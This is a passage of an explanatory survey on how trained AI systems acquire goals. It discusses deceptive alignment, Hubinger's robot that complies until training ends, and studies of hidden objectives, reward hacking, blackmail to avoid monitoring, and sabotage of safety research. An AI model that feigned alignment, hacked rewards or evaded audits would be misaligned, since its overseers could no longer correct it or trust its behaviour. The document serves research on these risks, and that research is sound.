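In the first kind of system, training adjusts the represented goal until it matches the specified objective. Such a system is *internally aligned*, meaning that it has internalized the objective. The second kind is *corrigibly aligned*. It learns about the specified objective as it learns about anything else, and its goal points to that part of its world model. It represents the goal by a description, such as "whatever training rewards", and uses its world model to find out what fits. The third kind is *deceptively aligned*. It also has the specified objective in its world model but wants something else, and it pursues the objective only because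 it expects that training would otherwise change what it wants.

The three can behave identically until something changes. Suppose the delivery robot reads a notice from its designers saying that, from tomorrow, it will be rewarded for handing a parcel to the person who ordered it and no longer for scanning it on the doorstep.

| What the robot wants | After it reads the notice, before any further training | When it thinks training is over |
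|---|---|---|
| Parcels scanned on doorsteps | Goes on scanning parcels on doorsteps | Goes on scanning parcels on doorsteps |
| Whatever training rewards | Hands parcels to people | Goes on handing parcels to people |
| Parcels on doormats, and to keep this goal | Hands parcels to people | Leaves parcels on doormats |

The first row assumes that the robot does not care what later versions of itself will do. If it does care, it has the same reason as the third robot to comply for now, so a system that internalized an earlier objective could become deceptive about a later one. The second robot comes closest to wanting reward, but it might want either to do whatever the reward is for or to get the reward itself. If it wants the reward itself, it would be as willing to falsify the log as to do the task.

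Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a robot on a small grid to show why a system might pursue one objective as a means to another. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and its designers can alter it after each of the first two but not later. If it goes to B in the first run, they will alter it and it will go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it can go to B in the remaining three.

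This reasoning holds only if the robot's goal extends to what happens after the robot has been altered, the robot knows roughly what training selects for, and it expects the threat of alteration to end. A robot that cared only about the current run would go to B. Once a system is fully deceptive, its own goal no longer affects what it does in training, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training would leave that goal more or less fixed.

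"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives reasons for expecting each of three outcomes, but calls its analysis speculative. A system could be internally aligned, with the training objective as its own goal. It could be corrigibly aligned, with a goal that points to whatever the objective is, or deceptively aligned, pursuing the objective only to protect a different goal. An internally aligned system can spend all its effort on the task, whereas the other two must also work out what the objective is. But those two can look up part of the objective in their surroundings, so they need to store less of it. A system might also learn to model the objective faster than training can change its goal, which would favor the other two outcomes. Corrigible alignment is difficult to reach because the system needs a good model of the objective before it can point to it, and by then it may have started to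 deceive.

None of the three guarantees the intended goal. The first and second robots both do what training rewards, so if residents approve of parcels that are neat but likely to be stolen, both robots will leave parcels that way.

### Reward as evidence

People and animals also learn from something like reward, and philosophers disagree about what it is. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) describes two conflicting demands on reward. It should be a simple signal that the body can produce from birth, because it has to drive learning, and it should also be what an agent is ultimately trying to get. He argues that nothing in us meets both.

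One proposal is that reward is the innate signal set off by things like food, sex and injury. This suits the standard account of learning, in which an animal keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward to expect from a situation $s$ and corrects it by the error

$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s),$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. A mouse hears a sound and then gets some cheese, for a reward of 1. It expected nothing, so the error is 1, and it now expects a reward of 1 when it hears the sound. The next time, the error is 0, although the cheese is just as good. But if mice and people ultimately want this signal, then science and love are only ways of setting it off, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced it directly.

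A second proposal is that reward is the satisfaction of the goals we have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children do well. This better describes what people care about. But we presumably learn these goals, and if learning needs a reward, it is hard to see what reward could have taught us the first ones.

De Font-Reaulx proposes separating the two roles. He treats a reward signal as evidence about a further quantity, *basic value*, that the mind tries to obtain. He compares this with seeing. Light on the retina carries information about how far away a tree is, but we see the tree's distance, not the light. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know how it works. Other information can also correct our estimates of basic value. For example, someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

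This is a modern form of Suárez's point about health, because the agent learns about what it wants from the signal but does not want the signal itself. It also resembles assistance games, which de Font-Reaulx cites, since both treat what the agent observes as evidence about a hidden goal. But it cannot be true of every system that learns from reward, because the robot with two scores had no estimate of any hidden quantity and its reward still changed what it did.

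It is also hard to say what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role, as whatever quantity regulates an agent's motivation, and he denies that anything in the world has to correspond to it. If a man called Kurt pursues holiness, for example, we could explain everything he does even if nothing is holy. But then the mouse's estimate could be about basic value or about future reward signals, and its learning would look the same in either case. The difference should appear when an agent discovers that a reward is counterfeit, since it should lose interest if it wants basic value but not if it wants the signal. Yet people who can't stop scrolling on their phones often know that it does them no good. De Font-Reaulx regards this as a malfunction that we can resist on reflection, as we sometimes do.

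His account also allows for agents that never find out what they basically value. He shows that the ordinary learning rule will lead an agent to estimate basic value correctly if its reward signals are right on average. But if healthy eating matters to the agent and the signal responds to sugar, the rule will lead it to sugar.

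## Experiments on which goals trained AI systems act on

AI researchers can test trained systems much as psychologists tested rats by devaluing their food, but with more control. They can choose what a system reads and what earns it reward, and they can alter its internal states directly.

### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known early experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play it from the picture on the screen. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally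 ignoring the coin. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal other than the intended one.

The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, because the coin is often in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may be due to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

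More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin far more often if just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a different group, found that agents could find coins anywhere in a level even if the coin's position had varied only within the last fifth of the level during training.

Langosco and colleagues got similar results in other games. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it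 opened the last chest. It sometimes also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

On the historical view, the function of the CoinRun agent's habit of running right is to get coins, because training selected the habit for doing so. An agent that runs past a coin has therefore failed at that function. This view is coherent, but it would not have helped anyone predict where the agent would go. The behavioural view more naturally describes the agent as pursuing the right-hand end of the level, although its behaviour fitted both goals until researchers moved the coin.

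It is less clear that the agent represented the right-hand end as a goal. The training method used a policy, which chose the actions, and an estimator, which predicted how much reward would follow from the current screen. The estimator predicted the most reward at the end wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times, leaving the place its estimator rated highest, so a prediction of its behaviour based on that rating would have been wrong.

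Langosco and colleagues also turned the behavioural view into a calculation. Given a path $\tau$ through a small maze, they compared two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first is the path's probability if something is pursuing a goal $R$, averaged over every square that could be the goal. The second is the path's probability if something is following a rule $d$ that need not aim at anything. Each $\eta$ gives the prior probabilities. In the table, a smaller number means a more probable path.

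| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that a goal explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal under training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation distinguishes an agent with the wrong goal from one that has lost its skills, but it requires a list of possible goals. This list is easy to write when each goal is a square in a small maze. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

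### Biases that a model had only read about

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can read about its own training, so researchers can vary what it learns about that training separately from what they reward. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

1. They trained a language model on documents about errors in *reward models*, the programs that predict which answers people will prefer and so supply the reward. For example, reward models supposedly gave recipes a higher score if they contained chocolate.
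2. They trained the model to exploit some of these errors, but not others.
3. They tested whether it would also exploit the errors that it had only read about.

The model did exploit an error it had never practised on. We would not expect this if training had only strengthened particular habits, such as adding chocolate. It is easier to explain if the model had acquired a goal that it represented as something like "whatever reward models score highly", and used its knowledge to work out what fitted that description. The result is hard to explain from the history of rewarded actions alone, and it favours the view that agents act on their goals as they understand them.

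Another possible explanation is that reading about a behaviour can be enough to produce it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, on 40,000 documents about fictional tests of a system called PRISM-4. In the documents, PRISM-4 behaved oddly, for example by being secretly loyal to a country. When the researchers told the trained model that it was PRISM-4, it behaved the same way, though nobody had rewarded it for the behaviour or shown it an example. A model that reads about chocolate in recipes might add chocolate for the same reason.

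Telling these explanations apart requires comparing models that have only read the documents, models that have only had the training, and models that have had both. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, made this comparison for a different trait. They wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems which cheat on coding tests prefer to judge actions by their consequences. Neither reading these documents nor learning to cheat made a model reason this way much more, but doing both did. So what a model has read can determine what it learns from a later reward. This makes the first explanation of Marks and colleagues' result more plausible but does not prove it.

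Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them how it had been trained. Three teams found the hidden objective by searching the training data, prompting the model in ways that exposed the objective, and using *sparse autoencoders*, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective. One technique from this work is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to conceal something as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

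Anthropic later reproduced the hidden objective in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on documents about 52 biases, and reports that the copy resists attempts to expose the objective through conversation alone. But models trained on documents may be unusually easy to audit by other means. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator examine each one 16 times, with ten guesses per attempt. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation, and 58% of the time with its best tool, which had a second model write many openings for the target to complete. With this tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against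 confessing. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

The auditors' success is therefore weak evidence about systems that acquire a goal in ordinary training. The features about reward models found inside Marks and colleagues' model are also weaker evidence of a goal than they might seem, because the model was trained on a lot of text about reward models. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which is better evidence that it used this knowledge as a goal.

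### What a model is told while it earns reward

Researchers can also change what a model is told during training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks whose tests were easy to cheat. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse elsewhere, for example by sabotaging AI safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but they did not become worse in these other ways. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*.

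Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. In some runs, they also told the model that its only goal was to pass and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They then averaged ten measures of bad behaviour, including whether the model would use blackmail to avoid being monitored by a new system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

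The researchers also tried to teach some models the same attitude before the coding training, by training them on about 56,000 documents explaining that cheating helps developers find and repair flaws in their tests.

| What the model learned about cheating | Bad behaviour after it had learned to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the hints | 0.25 to 0.36 in different runs |
| Instructions during training called it acceptable | About as low as in models that never learned to cheat |
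| Documents before training called it acceptable | 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs |

The models in the first two rows came to do much the same thing for the same reward, but they generalised differently. If the meaning of the instruction caused the difference, the effect of a reward depends on how the system understands what it is doing. A historical view that considers only actions and rewards leaves this out. Defenders of the historical view could add the instruction to the history, but they would then have to explain why a sentence changes what the reward selects, which is what the view based on representation is meant to explain.

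Training might instead have turned the instruction into a cue. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models to cheat on arithmetic problems, using prompts that included an extra sentence. The models cheated nearly every time the sentence was present and hardly ever without it. A model like this may have learned to cheat whenever it sees that sentence. Any harmful dispositions it acquired might then not show up in tests that omit the sentence.

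The wording of a training instruction seems to act partly through its meaning and partly as a cue. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a small model on examples of cheating and found that instructions encouraging cheating protected it much better than four unrelated instructions did. That should not have happened if any fixed sentence worked equally well as a cue. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that traces part of the effect to having any fixed prompt during training. It also cites a finding that a sentence resembling the training instruction can trigger bad behaviour even if it means the opposite.

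The size of the effect is also uncertain. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, found no clear benefit in a 2026 replication, and the average rate of bad behaviour was highest with their instruction to cheat. They agreed with a commenter that low rates and wide margins of error made this hard to interpret. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that the technique protects only partially against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, but notes that Anthropic has used it to train its Claude models.

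Jose and Stastny's results with documents are more surprising. The models that had read them spoke well of cheating, defended it in debate and approved of their own cheating answers, so by all these measures they believed it was acceptable. Yet they generalised worse than models that had read no documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents added the belief that cheating is acceptable without removing an older association between cheating and bad character, and may even have strengthened that association. The documents about judging by consequences did not conflict with any such association.

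The attitude these models expressed did not govern what they learned from reward. This is a problem for anyone who equates what a model represents with what it will assert and defend. However, Jose and Stastny tested only one model in one environment, and the models trained on the documents were already more willing to use blackmail before they learned to cheat. More extensive training on documents might also have changed the older association.

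### Whether models can describe what they learned

If an agent acts on a goal only as it understands that goal, one might expect it to be able to say what the goal is. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by training models to behave in a certain way, without ever describing the behaviour to them, and then asking them about themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of those experiments with open models.

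One model was trained to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards. When asked whether it preferred risk or safety, it described itself correctly every time. Another was trained to write insecure code, and it acknowledged this in 82% of its answers. A third played a game in which it had to get the user to say "ring" without saying the word itself or revealing its aim. When asked what word it wanted the user to say, it gave fitting answers 72% of the time, or 68% when the word was "spring". The third case comes closest to a represented goal, because the model had to identify a result it was trying to bring about.

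Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same answers without retraining the whole network, by adding a single fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to its internal activity. When they added the vector for risky choices and asked about insecure code, or the other way round, only 10% to 22% of the answers fitted, so the network was not just admitting to anything it was asked about.

But a steering vector could also work by making everything to do with risk more prominent. The model would then choose the gamble when offered one and say "risk" when asked about its preferences, without examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes similar evidence as a sign that models have some access to their own internal states. It also describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained two models to make choices by weighing several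 features, with randomly chosen weights. The models could report the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Making one topic more prominent would not explain that.

Models are much less accurate about the dispositions they have without such special training. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how twelve models behaved on nine tests, including tests of lying under pressure and giving in to a user who wrongly disagrees, and asked each model to predict its own rates from a description of each situation. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation. Showing each model the exact questions raised it to 0.24, but the model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with its behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better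 still, at 0.35. Newer and larger models showed no detectable advantage in predicting their own behaviour in particular.

In contrast, the earlier paper *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, and some predictions improved. But the training also changed the behaviour, so each model was partly describing how it behaved before the training. The one consistent effect of asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general was that they reported less harmful behaviour.

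The experiments by Betley and Bozoukov installed strong, simple dispositions, which may be easier for a model to describe than the many weak tendencies left by ordinary training. Even if a model describes its goals poorly, that does not refute the view that agents act on goals as they represent them. A robot can act on a representation of a doorstep without also representing itself as wanting parcels there. In practice, a model's account of its goals needs to be checked against other evidence.

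### Reading a goal inside a system and changing it

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of asking it about its goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open language model, move through a grid towards a goal square, and trained probes to recover facts from its internal activity as it moved. The model received the whole grid as text, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position, and chose one step at a time.

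1. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at a few positions near the end of the prompt.
2. They gave this activity to a probe, together with the coordinates of a square, and trained the probe to tell what was in the square.
3. With new grids, they asked the probe about every square and put the answers together as a map.

The maps were imprecise, but around 70% of squares were right, and the probe's best guess for the goal was on average less than two steps from the real goal, even in the largest grids. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been good moves on the decoded one. Like Williams's drinker, the model may have been acting sensibly on a false picture of its surroundings.

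This evidence is weaker than it looks because many mistaken moves would be correct on a slightly wrong map by chance. There are only four moves, and in open space two of them often lead towards the goal. If the model were following the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real grid. In the smallest grids, 97% of moves were best on the real grid and only 90% on the decoded one, and in the largest the two were about equal. Arghal and colleagues think the decoded maps didn't fit better because they had reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as good.

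Even a perfectly decoded goal might play no part in the model's choices. The prompt contains the goal's location, so traces of it may persist in the model's activity even if the model doesn't use them. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself rather than read it from the model's activity. At one grid size, a simple linear probe got only 39% of squares right, while a more complex one got about 76%.

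Arghal and colleagues therefore tried changing the model's internal activity directly, by *activation patching*. They took pairs of grids that called for different moves but differed only in the position of the goal or the agent, and copied internal activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, including attempts at the positions from which the probe had read its maps. Patching every layer at once did change the move, but only when done where the model was reading the grid or just before it gave its answer. In 144 control cases where both grids called for the same move, patching never changed it.

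The success of copying all layers shows that information about the grid affects the move, but copying everything the model encodes about a different grid is close to showing it that grid. The failures when copying single layers do not show that the model does not use its representation of the goal, because there may be copies of it elsewhere in the model. The experiment therefore does not show whether the model uses the map that the probe decoded to choose its moves.

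When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With no door in the grid, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from texts about games. It mostly pursued the goal in its instructions competently, but its training also seems to have given it a tendency to move toward keys, which the goal did not fully control.

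An earlier study came closer to changing a goal itself. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a mouse that had learned to find cheese in the upper right part of a maze. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked where the cheese was, and they could partly control where the mouse went by altering the activity in these channels. This is better evidence for a represented goal than decoding alone, because the mouse followed the altered representation rather than the actual cheese. But the mouse also tended to go to the upper right corner whether or not there was cheese in it. It therefore had at least two goals, and which one it followed depended on the maze.

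## Why a stated objective can miss what its designers meant

The researchers who trained the mouse could specify exactly what they wanted, because the maze was a program and the cheese's position was one of its variables. No such variable exists for whether a parcel has reached its owner, so the delivery robot's designers have to specify something else instead.

### Goals about things nobody observes

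People cannot directly observe most of what they want. Someone who orders a vase wants it to arrive whole, but she sees only patterns of light, from which she infers a box, and from the box a vase. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*. In 2020, the AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are mostly about latent variables in people's own models of the world, which makes it hard to say what a machine should learn when it learns those values.

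Suppose the resident is an ideal reasoner with a world model $M$. Her utility $u$ depends on latent variables $Z$, such as the state of the vase, and she chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$a^* \in \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_M[u(Z) \mid a].$$

The subscript means that the probabilities come from her model. A robot has a different model $M'$, with its own latent variables $Z'$. If it replaces $M$ with $M'$, the formula may no longer mean anything, because $M'$ may not contain $Z$. The robot needs a function $f$ that turns its own variables into hers, so that it can maximise $\mathbb{E}_{M'}[u(f(Z')) \mid a]$. The *pointers problem* is to find $f$, to say what would make one $f$ more correct than another, and to recognise when none exists.

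Maximising the resident's own estimate of how well things have gone would not reliably avoid the problem, because the resident can judge only what they see. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They will not mark a world down for a genocide that is out of view. If they mark down worlds where mass graves appear in the news, the AI may learn that they prefer genocides to go unreported. Similarly, a delivery robot that learns from residents' ratings of photographs may learn to protect the corners of the box rather than the vase.

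The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. But people would then have to predict the results, and they might lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a medieval farmer would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering. Watching what people choose does not reveal everything they care about either. A woman may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though this hope affects none of her choices now.

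Suppose the delivery robot tracks parcels by radio tags. Its model contains positions, signals and weather, but nothing about ownership. Its designers decide that a parcel counts as delivered when its tag is within a metre of the right doorstep. This choice of $f$ gives the right answer in every test, but it wrongly counts a parcel as delivered if the tag comes off and stays on the step after a thief takes the parcel. It also wrongly counts a parcel as undelivered if the robot meets the owner in the street and hands it over. The robot could instead use the resident's model, which has a variable for ownership, but it would then share her mistakes, such as a belief that her porch never floods.

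Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants it to be true that ghosts are happy, not just to believe it. Similarly, a resident might ask the robot to leave parcels with the caretaker, though the building has not had one for years. No $f$ will identify a caretaker, and her instruction does not settle what the robot should do instead.

### Concepts that another mind must share

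The problem is less severe for a concept like "tree". Wentworth points out that looking at one tree tells you something about others, so even an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) develops this idea into a theorem about when one agent's concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another's model.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and their models give the same probabilities for what they will see. Each model has a latent variable, and once you know its value, seeing $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. They prove that Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that you can work out its value from $X_1$ alone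 and also from $X_2$ alone.

The proof starts from the fact that any information $X_1$ and $X_2$ share has to pass through Bob's latent variable. If each observation determines Alice's variable, that variable is shared information, so Bob's must determine it. In the other direction, Bob might use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, since each trivially explains the connection between them. Alice's variable can be a function of his in both cases only if each observation determines it.

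The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it in any one part of the container, and once you know it, the details of one part give you almost no further information about a distant part. The theorem still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met, which matters because few real concepts would meet them exactly.

Whether the vase is whole fits the theorem less well. If the two observations are a photograph of the sealed box and the owner's message that evening, only the message reveals the state of the vase. The robot may still have a concept of an unbroken vase, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for this pair of observations. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some sets of observations have no such latent variable. Where one exists, two agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to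 it.

### When the machine changes its basic categories

Even a good translation can fail after the agent learns more. An agent's *ontology* is the set of basic states or things in its world model, and an *ontology shift* is a change in that set. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, leaving its goal without a clear meaning.

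Designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent that cares about its inputs may manipulate them, as the agents with delusion boxes did. He proposes to translate the goal instead. Let $U_0$ be the utility function over the old states $s$. For each new state $s'$, a map $\phi$ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The new utility is then an average of old ones:

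$$U_1(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U_0(s).$$

To choose $\phi$, de Blanc also uses a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones. A computer searches for the pair of maps that best meets two requirements:

1. Each model can stand in for the other when predicting the results of actions. To predict what a step to the right will do, for example, one can translate a new state into old ones with $\phi$, predict the result in the old model, and translate it back with $\psi$. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction.
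2. Corresponding states lead the agent to expect the same observations.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It believes the corridor has four places, then learns that there are five. The fourth column of this table shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, standing anywhere in the right half.

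| New place | Old places it corresponds to | New value if the goal was the right end | New value if the goal was the right half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent will go to the new right end, as most people would expect. But in the old corridor, the right end was also three steps from the left end, and in the new one these are different places. De Blanc admits that one could argue, with some strain, that the agent should stop one place short of the end. His method chooses the end largely because the agent can see when it has arrived there. If the programmers had cared about the distance from the left, perhaps because of a power socket in the wall, the method would have sent the agent to the wrong place. The old goal also didn't determine whether a middle place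 belongs to the right half, so the value of 0.5 comes from the method.

The method can fail for goals that concern hidden differences. Suppose a robot's old model has one state for a sealed box containing a real diamond and another for a sealed box containing a replica. If the two look the same and respond in the same way to everything the robot can do, a map that swaps them meets both requirements as well as one that doesn't. De Blanc deliberately ignores the labels of states and uses only the structure of the two models, so the method cannot translate the goal of an owner who wants the real diamond.

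The search also returns its best map even if that map is poor, so an agent that valued the happiness of ghosts would get a new goal even if nothing in its new model resembled a ghost. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, it takes too much computation for large ones, and even in the corridor the search got stuck at several inferior answers. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

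### A small error in a learned reward

Designers who use a reward model can check it by comparing its scores with people's on fresh examples. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study how far a good result on this test protects the designers. They measure the harm by *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does by the true reward than the best possible policy would. They prove two things:

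1. If the reward model's expected error on test data is low enough, then even in the worst case, a policy that optimises the learned reward will have low regret.
2. For any fixed level of expected error, there are realistic distributions of data on which a reward model can have that error and still produce a policy with high regret.

A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one, and $\varepsilon$ the average difference between them on the data. Suppose that every situation the robot could bring about makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data. The error in any one situation can then be at most $\varepsilon/p$. A policy $\hat\pi$ that is best by $\hat r$ can lose by overrating its own results and by underrating those of the truly best policy $\pi^*$, so its average reward per step, $J$, satisfies

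$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{p}.$$

A low enough $\varepsilon$ therefore guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the rarest situation.

Suppose the delivery robot can leave each parcel on the doorstep, which is truly worth 1, or in the recycling bin, which is worth 0. In the data, one delivery in 10,000 went into a bin. The reward model scores doorsteps correctly but gives bins 1.1. Its average error is 0.00011, so it would pass almost any test, but a robot that maximises the learned reward will put every parcel in the recycling. By this calculation, the designers would need an average error below 0.000005 to guarantee a regret below 0.1. If only one delivery in a million went into a bin, the error would have to be 100 times lower still.

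Fluri and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to this change in what the system encounters. The reward model learned from one range of behaviour, and optimising the policy leads to another. Engineers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, a form of *regularisation*, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain. A robot could learn to do exactly what the reward model rewards, and its owners would still lose their parcels. In the CoinRun experiments, by contrast, the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it.

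### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A reward can also go wrong by including people's ideas about how to reach a goal. Suppose the robot needs a key to get into a block of flats. Its designers give it 10 for reaching the owner's door, which ends the task. To encourage it to fetch the key, they add 0.1 for every step it holds the key. The robot earns 12 if it carries the key straight to the door in 20 steps, but 100 if it stands in the lobby with the key for 1,000 steps.

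*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight confusion of means with ends can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Its example has three states, which we can imagine as a robot being at the depot, holding the key, and delivering the parcel. The true rewards are 0 at the depot, −1 for each step with the key, and a large number $M$ for a delivery. At each step in the depot, the robot can try to leave, but it succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. Once it has the key, it can keep holding it or deliver the parcel, and after a delivery it returns to the depot.

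The *value* $V^*$ of a state measures how much reward the best policy can expect from there on, compared with its long-run average. Holding the key has a low reward but a high value, because a delivery can follow. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward $\hat r$ *conflates* the two to degree $\beta$ if, apart from changes of scale and starting point,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*.$$

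With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, the robot takes 17 steps on average to complete a round: 15 at the depot, one with the key and one delivering. The value of holding the key is about 16.8 higher than the value of being at the depot. If $\beta$ is 0.15, the learned reward for holding the key is therefore about $0.85 \times (-1) + 0.15 \times 16.8$, or 1.66.

| What the robot does | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
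|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key, delivers, and starts again | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Fetches the key and holds it for ever | −1 | 1.66 |

In this case, the robot holds the key forever once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.13. If a delivery is worth 1,000 and the chance of leaving the depot is one in 1,000, a $\beta$ of just over 0.002 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the policy that is best by the learned reward averages −1 per step, the lowest possible, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

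They identify two features of the example that make it so sensitive. The robot cannot return often to the high-reward state, and it can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value but low reward. They expect the same trouble in more complex environments with these features but have not proved it.

Standard reward learning tends to confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to stay healthy. An assistant that wrongly assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when it should have looked for healthier ice cream. Engineers usually ask people to compare short clips of behaviour. People consider both the reward in a clip and where the clip is heading, but the engineers assume that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. If each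 clip shows one step from the same starting point, the comparison depends only on the values of the states where the clips end. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this sort linking all the states, the learned reward equals the optimal value function $V^*$ plus a constant.

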